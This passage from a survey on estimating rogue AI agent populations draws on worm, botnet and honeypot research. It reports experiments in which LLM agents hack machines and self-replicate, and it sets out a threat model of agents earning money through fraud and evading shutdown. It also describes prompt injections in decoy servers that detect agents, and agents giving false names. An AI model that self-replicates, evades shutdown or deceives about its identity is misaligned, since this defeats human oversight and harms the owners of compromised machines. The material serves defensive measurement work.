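Guan and colleagues report that growth was linear at first and that the worm took about five days to reach half the network. This spread did not follow the epidemic curve. An epidemic curve that starts with one copy and passes through the same point would have a doubling time of one day. On that curve, about five machines would be infected after two and a half days, compared with eight or nine on a straight line. After seven days, about 26 would be infected, compared with an average of 20.4 in the experiment.

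A shared pool of GPUs may explain part of the difference. All copies in the main runs used this pool for their reasoning, so additional copies may have had to split the same computing power. Reserving targets and using a small network could also have contributed.

The set-up favoured the worm because every machine was vulnerable, none had defensive software, and each could reach all the others. The shared pool also meant that the worm did not have to set up its own model on a captured GPU. In a separate test of that step, full replication succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

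The density of vulnerable targets matters especially. Code Red wasted only one probe on an invulnerable address, whereas this worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the worm spent as long on each of the others, β would fall by about 90%. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no features for hiding, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* interprets the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation.

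Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested a similar process with several models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a vulnerable machine and start a working copy of a model there. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 81%.

Multiplying these success rates by the number of attempts per unit of time gives β, so β/γ exceeds 1 only if a copy makes enough attempts before someone removes it. It needs more than three attempts at a 33% success rate and slightly more than one at 81%. The 81% would apply only to the first step, because Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen, whose files are public, rather than itself. The next generation would have Qwen's success rate.

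### Which assumptions carry over

The model assumes that each copy is equally likely to reach any target, but agents can look for targets through search engines, stolen passwords and lists of known machines. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) generalises the epidemic threshold to any network of contacts. In the simplest case, an outbreak can grow when b × λ / γ exceeds 1, where b is the infection rate along one link and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are linked.

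If every machine has ten links, λ is 10. If 10,000 machines each connect only to one central server, λ is 100, although the average machine has about two links. An agent that reached such a server could spread even if b were far too low for it to spread in an evenly connected network with the same number of links.

Choosing targets deliberately can also slow growth if copies choose the same ones. The first version of Code Red started its random number generator from the same value on every machine, so all copies probed the same lists of addresses. Staniford and colleagues note that it spread linearly and never infected many machines. Copies of one language model with the same instructions could make a similar mistake if they all favoured the same targets. The reservations in the Toronto experiment prevented this, but they required the copies to communicate.

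The placement of monitoring sensors matters more when worms do not choose their targets at random. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2005), in *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms*, found that monitored addresses should be as widely distributed as possible, especially for worms that scan addresses in sequence.

A constant β requires the software to behave the same way for the whole outbreak. Code Red ran the same program throughout, but an agent can change its method after a failure, take up a new tool or receive a better model. These changes may raise β during an outbreak. β may also fall once the easy targets are gone, as the slowing growth in the Toronto experiment suggests.

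N, the number of vulnerable machines, can also change. Code Red's targets shared one flaw, so a single patch protected them. The Toronto worm could use many kinds of weakness. It also read public security advisories, and in 41 of 67 attempts it gained full control of machines whose flaws had become public only after the model's training ended. Each new advisory can therefore add machines to N, and a patch removes a machine only if it has no other weakness the worm can use.

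The equation also assumes that machines are removed independently, one at a time. This suits a worm with no central host, but many agents depend on a commercial provider's model, and the provider could stop all of them at once by closing an account. That would cause a sudden drop in I, which no constant γ can represent. The design from Toronto avoids this dependence by running models on captured GPUs and redirecting requests when one fails, though it would still stop if defenders removed every GPU it could reach.

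### Growth limited by computing power

Even Slammer ran short of bandwidth. Its copies sent probes as fast as their connections allowed, and later copies had to compete with earlier ones (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Growth slowed after about three minutes, when many vulnerable machines were still uninfected.

A language-model agent needs GPUs as well as bandwidth. Suppose the available GPUs can support M copies working at once. While I is below M, growth can be exponential. Above M, additional copies have to wait, so new infections cannot exceed βM per unit of time, however many machines the agent has captured, and the population grows at most linearly. In the Toronto network, only five of the 33 machines were designated as GPU hosts.

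An agent that pays for its computing power needs a profit. Let each copy earn e dollars a day and cost c to run, and let it cost s to start another. If all profits go into new copies,

β = (e − c) / s

A copy that earns $12 a day, costs $10 a day to run and needs $40 to start another can finance a new copy every 20 days, so the population doubles about every two weeks. If earnings fall to $10 a day, growth stops, even if millions of suitable machines are available to rent.

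Clymer, Wijk and Barnes described agents of this kind in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In their scenario, rogue agents obtain money, acquire computing power, run more copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. The authors estimated that 5% of the market for business email compromise, in which fraudsters trick companies into sending them payments, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They found no decisive barrier to a population equivalent to thousands or millions of human workers, but they disagreed about how likely rogue agents were to reach a large scale.

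Estimates of the maximum population depend heavily on the assumed income and running costs. If the agents together earned $300 million a year and each copy cost $10,000 a year to run, the population could not exceed 30,000. At $1,000 per copy, the limit would be 300,000. Both figures assume that the income is secure, but criminals could use the same models to compete for the same victims, which would reduce what each copy earns.

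The experiments of 2026 answer some of the doubts about this scenario. Guan and colleagues note that earlier tests of self-replication did not require an agent to spread by breaking into varied machines. Their worm spread this way, and it used captured computing power, so it needed no income. But it only had to find weaknesses that the researchers had planted. Nobody was trying to remove it, so the experiment gives no value for γ, which is needed to determine whether such a worm would grow or die out on the open internet.

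γ matters more when growth is slow. Administrators could do nothing about Slammer in its first ten minutes, but they have time to react to a worm that takes five days to infect half of a small, undefended network. They will have less time as models become faster and cheaper to run.

### Three rates in one curve

Observers outside a laboratory see actions, such as probes, page requests or login attempts. The number they detect in a given period is

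detections = population × activity per agent × chance of detecting an action

Growth factors therefore multiply as well:

growth in detections = growth in population × growth in activity × growth in detection

If detections double while activity per agent rises by 50% and the chance of detection stays the same, the population has grown by a factor of 2/1.5 = 1.33, or by a third. If the chance of detection has also risen by 50%, the population has shrunk.

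| Detections | Activity per agent | Chance of detection | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubled | unchanged | unchanged | doubled |
| doubled | up 50% | unchanged | up 33% |
| doubled | up 50% | up 50% | down 11% |

Under steady exponential growth, the growth rate of detections is the sum of the growth rates of the population, activity per agent, and the share of activity detected. If detections double every three months and activity per agent doubles every six, the population doubles every six months, provided that the share detected does not change. Zou and colleagues could estimate population growth with their filter only because they assumed that activity per agent and the share detected were constant. That assumption was reasonable for the first hours of Code Red, but it is much less reasonable for agents over a year in which operators install faster models and websites add new detection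 rules.

Estimating the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm from its peak probe rate would have given less than a fifth of the true number. The total rate peaked at about 55 million probes a second. Early in the outbreak each copy had sent about 4,000 a second, and dividing the first figure by the second gives fewer than 14,000 infected machines, when there were at least 75,000. Congestion had cut the number of probes per machine that got through, while the worm continued to spread.

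Counting distinct agents instead of actions helps only if the observer already sees most agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of being seen in a month, doubling its activity raises that chance to almost 2%, and the count nearly doubles with no new agents. If the chance is already 99%, the same change raises the count by at most 1%.

To separate the three rates, an observer needs measurements from other sources. Zou and colleagues proposed monitors at the exits of local networks, which record most of the traffic an infected machine sends and can measure its activity directly. For agents, a model provider's logs could serve the same purpose, though only for that provider's customers. An observer could also send a fixed set of test agents past the detector every month. If the detector flagged 40% of their actions in January and 60% in June, the change in detection alone would have raised the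 count by half.

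## Counting the members of botnets

The hijacked machines in a botnet, called bots, have to contact their controller's server or one another to receive instructions. This traffic gives researchers far more data than the stray probes that reach a network telescope. In a few cases, researchers have had an identifier for almost every machine, so they could check how far off the cruder counts were.

### Routes to a count

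The most direct way to count a botnet's members is through its control channel. Researchers can join a botnet by running a captured copy of its software in a controlled environment. Many early botnets used chat channels, where one member could often see the others. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, note that most controllers later switched to stripped-down servers, which don't show a bot the other members. To count the members of such a botnet, researchers have to take over the channel so that the bots report to them.

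Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server, and each bot keeps a list of others. A crawler requests one bot's list, contacts every address on it to request more lists, and continues until no new addresses turn up.

The remaining methods infer size from indirect records, such as the source addresses of infected traffic or the traces left by name lookups. When a bot looks up its control server's name, the local DNS server stores the answer for a while, and researchers can check whether it is still there. If it is, at least one infected machine probably uses that DNS server, but there could equally be 10,000. Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007), in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, found such traces at 11% of the 800,000 DNS servers they probed, and warned against converting that share into a number of bots. Repeated probes reveal a little more, because a stored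 answer that reappears soon after it expires suggests frequent lookups. *Peeking Through the Cloud* uses cache probing to estimate infected populations, though the high accuracy it claims is for ranking websites by popularity.

### Large footprints, small live populations

Abu Rajab and colleagues tracked 472 botnet channels over 300 days. A botnet's footprint, the total number of machines it had ever infected, could exceed 100,000, while its live population, the number online at once, was normally a few thousand. Live populations were smaller because control servers could handle only so many connections and bots came and went quickly. If a botnet gained 100,000 members evenly over the 300 days and had 3,000 online at any moment, each member would have spent an average of nine days online.

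The footprint is more useful for estimating how many owners need to clean their machines, and the live population is more useful for estimating how large an attack the controller could launch today.

Even a complete list of a channel's members may overstate the number of machines. Controllers sometimes ordered bots to open additional connections, known as clones. In 20 botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000 machines, Abu Rajab and colleagues counted 2,383,500 clones, or about 18 per machine. Controllers also temporarily lent bots to other botnets, so adding up the botnets would count some machines twice. Counting agent instances would similarly overstate the number of operators, since one operator can run many instances.

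### Torpig: 182,800 machines, 1.2 million addresses

The Torpig botnet stole bank and credit card details. Its bots calculated the domain names of their control servers from the date. Stone-Gross and colleagues worked out the calculation and registered upcoming names before the criminals did. From 25 January 2009 the bots reported to the researchers' server every 20 minutes, until the criminals changed the calculation ten days later.

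Each report included an identifier that the bot usually derived from the model and serial number of the machine's hard disk. The researchers recorded 180,835 identifiers. In 2,079 cases, reports with the same identifier differed in details such as the operating system or language settings. The researchers counted each combination of identifier and details as a separate machine, which raised the total to 182,914. They then removed 40 machines whose identifiers came from standard virtual machines (simulated computers that analysts often use to study malware) and 74 that sent requests no real bot would send, leaving 182,800.

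| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines over ten days | 182,800 |
| Addresses over ten days | 1,247,642 |
| Addresses per day, on average | 179,866 |
| Machines online at once, on average | 48,532 |

The number of addresses differs from the number of machines mainly because internet providers lend addresses to customers and later reassign them. One machine changed address 694 times in ten days. Providers also differ a lot in how often they reassign addresses. The United States had more than twice as many infected machines as Germany, but an address count would make Germany look twice as badly infected, because German machines used 13.35 addresses each on average and American ones 2.90.

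Address sharing, by contrast, makes the count too low. About 79% of the machines were behind a router, firewall or similar device that can give many computers the same public address. In one group, 9,336 bots shared 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two thirds of them. For the botnet as a whole, reassignment clearly inflated the count more than sharing reduced it, but the opposite could easily be true of a botnet with more victims in offices.

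Over a single hour, there were only 1.3% fewer machines than addresses, because few machines changed address that quickly. The daily address count is close to the ten-day footprint only by coincidence, because counting addresses inflated the figure by about as much as the shorter period reduced it.

Counting addresses would also have made the botnet appear to grow steadily. The researchers saw more than 75% of the machines within the first 48 hours, but new addresses kept appearing at an average of 4,690 an hour.

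### Storm: researchers counting one another

Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues crawled Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet, in 2007 and 2008 and reported the results in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*. On a typical day, simply counting identifiers gave more than 900,000 bots and counting addresses gave more than 300,000, but the true number was probably below 40,000.

Some of the excess in counts of the Storm botnet came from file-sharing programs, which at first used the same network. In one 24-hour snapshot, only 35% of the nodes (members of the network) were infected. One rule for telling infected nodes from the others classed 94% of the nodes as Storm, while another classed only one as Storm.

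Other research groups and saboteurs also made counting harder. In April 2008 Kanich and colleagues listed seven other parties on the part of the network that only Storm was supposed to use. One, in Germany, was flooding it with thousands of fake addresses. Another, on the US East Coast, used 257 identifiers behind a single address. The team's own crawler picked a new random identifier for every message, so over time it would have looked to others like millions of bots.

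Because of a programming error, the Storm botnet's software could generate only 32,767 different identifiers, so a node with any other identifier was an impostor. The error also made identifiers useless for counting machines, because several machines could have the same one. If 40,000 machines each drew an identifier at random, they would have only about 23,100 different identifiers between them.

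The crawler could also miss real bots, because many home routers block unsolicited incoming messages. In January 2008 the team changed the crawler so that more bots behind such routers would contact it or stay in contact. It recorded 22,833 active nodes the day before the change and 37,472 the day after. Some of that rise may be ordinary variation, but a botnet is unlikely to grow by 64% in two days, so most of it probably came from the change to the crawler.

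Kanich and colleagues recommend that researchers not assume identifiers and addresses are persistent or unique until someone has checked independently. Few botnets have had a flaw that made this as easy to check as Storm's did.

### Conficker: counting by behaviour

The Conficker worm had no identifier that observers could read. The security company F-Secure ran a server that received the bots' reports and logged more than 350,000 IP addresses in one day. F-Secure tried to distinguish machines that shared an address by the browser and system descriptions they sent, but this worked poorly for companies with standardised computers.

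Weaver (2010), in *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation*, proposed estimating the number of infected machines from the worm's behaviour instead of counting addresses. Machines with the Conficker-C variant all ran the same code and looked for peers by probing random addresses in a recognisable way. Laboratory tests suggested that each machine sent probes at a steady rate of about 2,400 an hour. An observer monitoring 0.15% of IPv4 addresses should therefore receive about 3.6 probes an hour from each machine. If 36,000 probes arrive in an hour, the estimate is 10,000 machines, regardless of how many addresses the probes came from.

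Machines don't always probe at their normal rate. The rate could jump to eight or ten times normal, perhaps after a restart, and then gradually fall. If one machine in ten were probing at nine times the normal rate, dividing total probes by the normal rate would give 18,000 machines when there were 10,000. Weaver's model therefore lets each machine switch between being off, in a burst, and returning to normal, and uses the hourly counts to estimate how often machines switch. When both the rates and the number of machines are uncertain, the model has the same ambiguity as telescope counts.

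Raw address counts for this version of the worm differed by a factor of up to 167. Weaver's data contained 33.6 million addresses over 51 days in March and April 2009. The industry group fighting the worm had seen the C variant at 1.2 million addresses, according to Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*. Kaspersky, a security company, found 200,652 addresses in the worm's peer-to-peer network in 24 hours, according to The Register's *Conficker botnet wake up call only pinged zombie minority* (2009). All three could be accurate counts of addresses over different periods and from different vantage points.

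### Correcting for address changes

Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023), developed a correction called CARDCount. If a machine keeps each address for a time d and researchers watch for a time T, the estimate is

machines = addresses × d / (d + T)

Suppose a provider reassigns addresses every day and researchers watch for a week. Each machine will appear under eight addresses on average, because the week usually starts and ends partway through the time a machine keeps an address. So 800 addresses correspond to 100 machines. CARDCount makes this calculation separately for each provider's network, using the range of address lifetimes observed there.

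The lifetimes come from RIPE Atlas, a collection of measurement devices that volunteers host around the world. Each device has a permanent identifier, so Böck and colleagues could also test the method on a population of known size. They compared it with another method, which adds up the largest number of addresses active at once in each network.

| 28 days of data | Addresses | CARDCount | Rival method |
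|---|---|---|---|
| RIPE Atlas devices (true number = 1) | 5.12 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Hajime botnet, selected networks | 33,496 | 7,269 | 3,521 |
| Mirai botnet, selected networks | 37,389 | 8,654 | 2,673 |

The rival method did slightly better on the test devices, which are almost always on. In a simulation where an observer saw each device in only 30% of hours, the rival's estimate fell to 0.48 of the true number, while CARDCount's fell only to 0.89. Hajime and Mirai infected household devices such as routers and cameras, and their bots come and go much more than the test devices do, so CARDCount is probably more accurate for them too.

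The paper describes CARDCount as 51.6% more accurate than the rival method for Hajime and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai. But nobody knows the botnets' true sizes, so these percentages are only the gaps between the two methods' estimates. The estimates cover only networks with enough test devices, and those networks contained 1.5% of Hajime's addresses and 3.9% of Mirai's.

CARDCount can't correct for bots that share an address. At least 9.5% of all Hajime addresses had two or more bots active over the same period. CARDCount also undercounts short-lived bots. Seven bots that each last a day and use one address look the same as one bot that changes address daily for a week, so the method would report about one bot.

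### Incentives to exaggerate

Technical problems can make a count too high or too low, but publishers tend to benefit from high counts. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, examined botnet estimates in 2011 and found "a significant incentive for overestimation", as eWeek reported. Large numbers attract attention, and organisations that describe a larger threat have a better chance of funding. Common estimates at the time were 7 to 9 million machines for Conficker, over 13 million for Mariposa and 30 million for Bredolab. Publishers often did not explain how they had reached such figures.

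This is evidence of a motive to inflate counts, but not of how much anyone inflated a particular number. Companies that sell agents, or protection against them, have much the same motive today.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists often estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, called *capture–recapture*, works for any hidden population if researchers can recognise a member that appears in both samples.

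Suppose one website records 400 agents, a second records 300, and 60 appear in both records. The first site's agents make up 60/300, or 20%, of the second sample. If the second sample is representative, the first site recorded about 20% of the whole population, which must then be 400/0.2 = 2,000. In general,

population = first sample × second sample / overlap = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400, and the other errors can be much larger. Weaver points out that simple capture–recapture requires a population that does not change between samples, direct observation of its members, and an equal chance of catching each one. The samples must also be independent, so that being in one does not change a member's chance of being in the other.

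Dependence can arise simply because some agents are easier to detect than others. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 agents visit many websites and the other 1,500 visit few. The first site records 250 of the busy agents and 150 of the quiet ones, and the second records 200 and 100. The samples still contain 400 and 300 agents, but the expected overlap is now 250 × 200/500 + 150 × 100/1,500 = 110, and the estimate drops to about 1,090.

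Dependence can also raise the estimate. If a group of agents divides websites among its members, as the copies of the Toronto worm divided machines, an agent that visits one site is less likely to visit the other, so the overlap shrinks.

Suppose another 3,000 agents never visit either website. Both samples and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 2,000 when the true number is 5,000. A third sample can help to detect dependence between the first two, but the estimate will still leave out agents that none of the samples can catch.

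| Situation | Overlap | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 60 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A quarter of the agents are conspicuous | 110 | 1,091 | 2,000 |
| Another 3,000 agents are uncatchable | 60 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Half the agents are replaced between samples | 30 | 4,000 | 2,000 live, 3,000 in all |
| The analyst misses half the matches | 30 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

If some agents are replaced between the two samples, the estimate matches neither the live population nor the footprint. When an agent returns under a different address, the match is missed and the estimate rises. Two agents that share an address can produce a false match, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. An analyst who knows only that samples of 400 and 300 addresses have 30 in common can't tell which of these problems occurred, if any.

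### Applying the methods to agents

Counting addresses by the hour worked for Torpig because its bots reported every 20 minutes and mostly kept the same address for more than an hour. The same method would overcount live agents, because many finish in less than a minute. If a million 45-second runs were spread evenly over a day, an hourly count would include about 42,000 of them, roughly 80 times the number running at any moment. A window of a few seconds would reduce the overcount, but most live agents would not contact the observer in that time.

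Capture–recapture has the same problem. If the second sample is taken an hour after the first, almost none of the original instances will still be running, so the overlap will be close to zero and the estimate enormous. The method may work better for counting operators, who can stay active for months, if both samples record an identifier such as an account or a signing key.

IP addresses are at least as unreliable for counting agents as for counting bots. Thousands of instances can share one address at a cloud provider, and one agent can switch providers during a task. CARDCount would not correct for these switches, because they do not follow any provider's schedule for reassigning addresses.

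Agents also lack a persistent identifier, and one derived from hardware might not tell them apart. Torpig's identifier was the same on every standard virtual machine of a given type, which is how the researchers spotted other analysts. Agents often run in identical virtual machines, so a similar identifier could make a thousand of them look like one.

Weaver's method is also hard to apply to agents. It relies on every machine running the same program at a roughly known rate, but one copy of an agent may send three requests for its task while another copy sends 3,000 for a different task. Taking over a control channel would reveal at most the agents that use it, and most agents on the internet don't share a controller.

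The use of RIPE Atlas suggests that researchers could run agents with permanent labels at the main cloud providers and record how often each agent's address changes and how many agents share an address. They could then correct counts of ordinary agents at those providers and estimate how often capture–recapture would miss a match.

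## Decoy servers that attract agents

Researchers who count bots look for a known program, but those who count agents first have to find out whether a visitor is an agent. They can test this with a *honeypot*, a decoy system with no legitimate users, set up to attract and record intruders. Unlike a network telescope, a honeypot answers its visitors, so it can give them something to react to.

In an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on detecting AI attackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect honeypot alerts to have almost no false positives, because any visit to a honeypot is suspicious. That is true for detecting uninvited visitors, but most alerts are probably false positives for detecting agents, because password-guessing scripts, botnets, human hackers and research scanners also visit honeypots.

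### Palisade Research's login servers

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes decoys that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, put online in late 2024. The decoys imitate poorly protected servers that accept remote logins. The team placed them at ten addresses in several countries, gave them sensitive-sounding domain names and listed them on search engines that hackers use to find machines.

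To tell agents from scripts, the team used *prompt injection*, which means placing text where a language model will read it and is meant to treat it as an instruction. In the login banner, the output of common commands and some files, they included text asking any language model to run a meaningless command or answer a simple question. An ordinary script ignores such text, but a curious person might obey it, so the team also timed the replies. Its own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, usually replied within 1.7 seconds, too quickly for a person to read the text and type an answer. Most scripts were just as fast, so speed alone is weak evidence of an agent.

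A visitor that follows the embedded text counts as a possible agent, and one that also replies quickly counts as a confirmed agent. The timing test may fail to confirm real agents, because a model that reasons at length before each command could easily take ten seconds and look like a person.

The 2025 paper reported eight possible agents. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 14 in December 2025. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report the dashboard's count from early 2026.

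| Reading | Attempts | Possible agents | Confirmed agents | Possible agents per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | not given | 0.98 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 | under 0.67 |

At least one of the first eight was probably a person. This visitor followed the embedded text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a human attacker.

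The dashboard also shows that the 14 detections came from only seven addresses, two of them neighbouring. The three confirmed detections came from addresses that appear only once. No detection from a repeat address passed the timing test, so the repeat visitors may have been people who noticed the odd text and came back to play with it.

### A share of attempts

The December figures amount to one possible agent per 1.2 million attempts and one confirmed agent per 5.5 million. Agents' share of attempts can be much smaller than their share of attackers. Suppose 1,000 scripts each try 8,000 passwords and ten agents each connect once. Agents then make up about 1% of attackers but only one in 800,000 attempts.

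The measured share of agents therefore depends on how many attempts scripts make. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts, and the top ten made about 5% of the total. If the scripts guessed twice as fast, the share of agents would halve even if the agents behaved the same.

Researchers also can't extrapolate this rate to the whole internet. Multiplying it by all the world's login attempts would assume that agents are as common elsewhere as at these ten addresses, and that every agent follows the embedded text. Attackers with capable agents may well prefer valuable targets to random weak servers. Most agents never try to break into anything, so these decoys provide no information about how many of them exist.

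### When a decoy detects nothing

A decoy that detects no agents still provides some information. Suppose a share q of sessions would trigger the detector. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them all fail to trigger it is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 independent sessions pass without a detection, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of sessions would trigger the detector. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

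This limit covers only agents that visit the decoy and react to it. If only one visiting agent in ten reacts, the limit on all visiting agents rises to 3%. If none react, there is no limit, however many sessions the operator records.

Between December 2025 and early 2026, Palisade's decoys recorded at least 4.4 million more attempts but no new possible agents. This is weak evidence that agents have become rarer. At the earlier rate, the decoys should have recorded about 3.7 possible agents, and the chance of recording none would be only 2.5% if detections were independent. But the earlier detections came in clusters. If one counts addresses instead, the expected number of new ones is 1.8 and the chance of none is 16%. The lack of detections could also mean that the embedded text has become less effective against newer models.

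### Decoys that imitate AI services

In 2026 several teams set up decoys that look like AI infrastructure. These decoys attract attempts to steal computing power or passwords, which may come from people or from programs that are not agents.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. Over 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests asked only for the software version or information about the models. The study classifies attacks but doesn't test whether the visitors were AI.

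A few visitors apparently tried to run an agent on the model that the decoy pretended to host, since they offered it tools for reading and writing files. An agent's model receives the agent's instructions and the results of its actions, so such a decoy could reveal far more than a login server does, at least until its canned replies broke the agent.

The data also allow a rough capture–recapture estimate of how many addresses were looking for such servers. Simple versions of the decoy recorded 1,799 addresses and more responsive versions recorded 1,859, with an implied overlap of 865. This gives an estimate of 1,799 × 1,859 / 865, or about 3,900 addresses. The true number is probably higher, because both versions ran on the same two networks and a scanner that found one was more likely to find the other. The data don't show how many of the addresses belonged to agents.

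In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) imitated 14 AI services on one server for eight weeks and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. They planted fake access keys and put unique markers in some replies. A returned marker would suggest that a language model had processed the reply. Nobody used a planted key, and no marker came back.

By the rule of three, the upper limit for returned markers would be 0.012% of requests or 0.13% of addresses. Even the second figure is too low, because about 71% of the addresses sent only one request and so could not return a marker. Excluding them leaves about 680 addresses and raises the limit to 0.44%. The real limit is higher still because only some replies carried a marker. Hammouchi and Lenzini sensibly make no claims about the wider population.

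Other decoys imitate servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use outside tools and data. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, tried three versions in 2025: an open server, one that required a key, and a developer's server with a deliberately exposed key. It observed no attacks specific to MCP (mbgsec, *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots*, 2025).

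A different MCP decoy attracted more interest between May and July 2026, according to OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*. Of roughly 1,000 sources, 596 used the protocol and 24 exploited the server. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with so few attackers, one or two busy ones could account for most of that growth. Using an agent protocol also does not prove that a source is an agent, since an ordinary script can send the same messages.

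The boldest identification comes from a decoy website, where a researcher attributed 58 requests in 19 minutes to an AI agent, according to a summary on daily.dev. The visitor switched between several tools, found fake passwords in the page's source code and changed strategy partway through. But all the requests came from one exit node of Tor, an anonymity network whose users share exit nodes, so some of the switching could have come from different people.

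| Decoy | Sample | Evidence about the visitors | Agents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama servers (Elzer and colleagues) | 290,887 requests, 2,793 addresses | content of requests | not tested |
| 14 AI services (Hammouchi and Lenzini) | 24,192 requests, 2,342 addresses | reuse of planted keys and markers | 0 |
| MCP server (OffSeq) | about 1,000 sources | commands and tool calls | 24 attackers of unknown type |
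| Website (daily.dev) | 58 requests, 1 address | pattern of behaviour | 1 claimed |

Requests are an even worse measure of visitors than addresses. The first two decoys drew similar numbers of addresses, but one received 12 times as many requests as the other. A single address sent one of the Ollama decoys 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of all requests in that study.

### Making visitors identify themselves

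In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that require visitors to give identifying information before getting access. One server releases fake passwords only to a visitor that names its language model and writes several short work records. Models have recognisable writing habits, so these records help to identify the model if the name is missing or implausible.

The researchers tested 15 models, which attacked the decoys through several *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. The method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that collected both names and text.

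They also compared this approach with a prompt injection like Palisade's. Asking for the model's name as part of the connection procedure produced the right name in 14 of 15 runs. The injection produced it in none of 30, though by the rule of three its true success rate could still be as high as 10%, and the runs covered only five models. All the agents recognised the injection, but they still responded to it 27 times, with empty messages or false names. Palisade's decoys count any obedient response, so they might still detect some newer agents.

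Every visitor in these tests was an agent, so the 90% is the accuracy of naming the model when the visitor is already known to be an agent. The tests provide no false-positive rate for people or scripts. A script that sends a copied model name would look like an agent until someone examined its writing.

Counting the declared names would also be a mistake. In one run, an agent using the model Grok-4.6 connected 123 times and gave 41 different names, counting alternative spellings as one name. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

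Pasquini and colleagues have recorded real attacks in a small live deployment. In one attack, the decoy identified the model as DeepSeek-V4.1, running in a harness the team had never tested. They call such findings sparse and give no total, but they plan a much larger network.

### Proposals for a permanent network

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund research on agent honeypots, and they want existing honeypot operators to start recording agent activity. They argue that laboratory tests measure what agents can do but not how many attackers use them. Decoys with defences of varying difficulty could track how capable real attacking agents are, and pooled data could reveal campaigns that no single operator would notice.

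They also suggest placing decoys near things that a self-sustaining agent would need, such as graphics processors, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A related proposal from the AI safety community is to advertise goods and services that a rogue agent would value but most people and companies would not. Obvious decoys would catch unsophisticated agents, and better-hidden ones would catch more capable agents. Starting while such agents are still rare would establish a baseline number of visits.

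Simple decoys are inexpensive. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that Palisade's system cost about $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run. It confirmed three agents in about 14 months, far too few to reveal a trend. To have an 80% chance of recognising that the number of agents had doubled, a network would need about 25 detections in the first period and 50 in the second. If detections and costs both rose in proportion to the number of addresses, a network ten times the size of Palisade's could make about 25 detections a year, and would cost about $80,000 to set up and $20,000 a year to run.

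Convincing decoys are much more expensive. A single server that lets intruders use a full operating system costs between $61,000 and $120,000 a year, and Amazon's network of tens of thousands of decoys costs an estimated $11 million to $30 million.

Cheap decoys are also easier to recognise. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoys choose their answers from a fixed set, so a visitor can expose them by asking a question that requires reasoning. Elzer and colleagues received more than 31,000 arithmetic questions, probably from visitors checking for a working model. A decoy backed by a real model could answer them, but it would cost more to run and attackers could abuse the model. Human experts can still be easy to fool, though agents may be harder to deceive. In one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, only one of about 60 professional security testers correctly identified a decoy.

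Biased sampling is the more serious problem, because a larger network does not remove it. A thousand poorly secured login servers would give a precise count of the agents that attack such servers, but would miss the agents that don't. If the decoys stayed the same, the network could still track the agents it attracts over time, especially if its operators regularly sent in test agents to measure how many react.

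A decoy for rogue agents that offers to rent out computing power without asking for identification would also attract criminals, whose agents might behave exactly like agents with no operator. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe telling the two apart as an unsolved problem. A honeypot operator would probably need records from a model or cloud provider to find out whether anyone was controlling a visiting agent.

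## Traffic logs from websites and network operators

Most agents do routine tasks on ordinary websites and have no reason to visit a decoy, but their requests pass through companies that operate between websites and visitors. Content delivery networks such as Cloudflare carry traffic for millions of sites, and bot-management companies such as HUMAN Security and DataDome screen visitors to the websites of shops, airlines and publishers. These companies see far more traffic than any researcher does, and many claims that agents are taking over the web are based on their figures.

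### How a request gets its label

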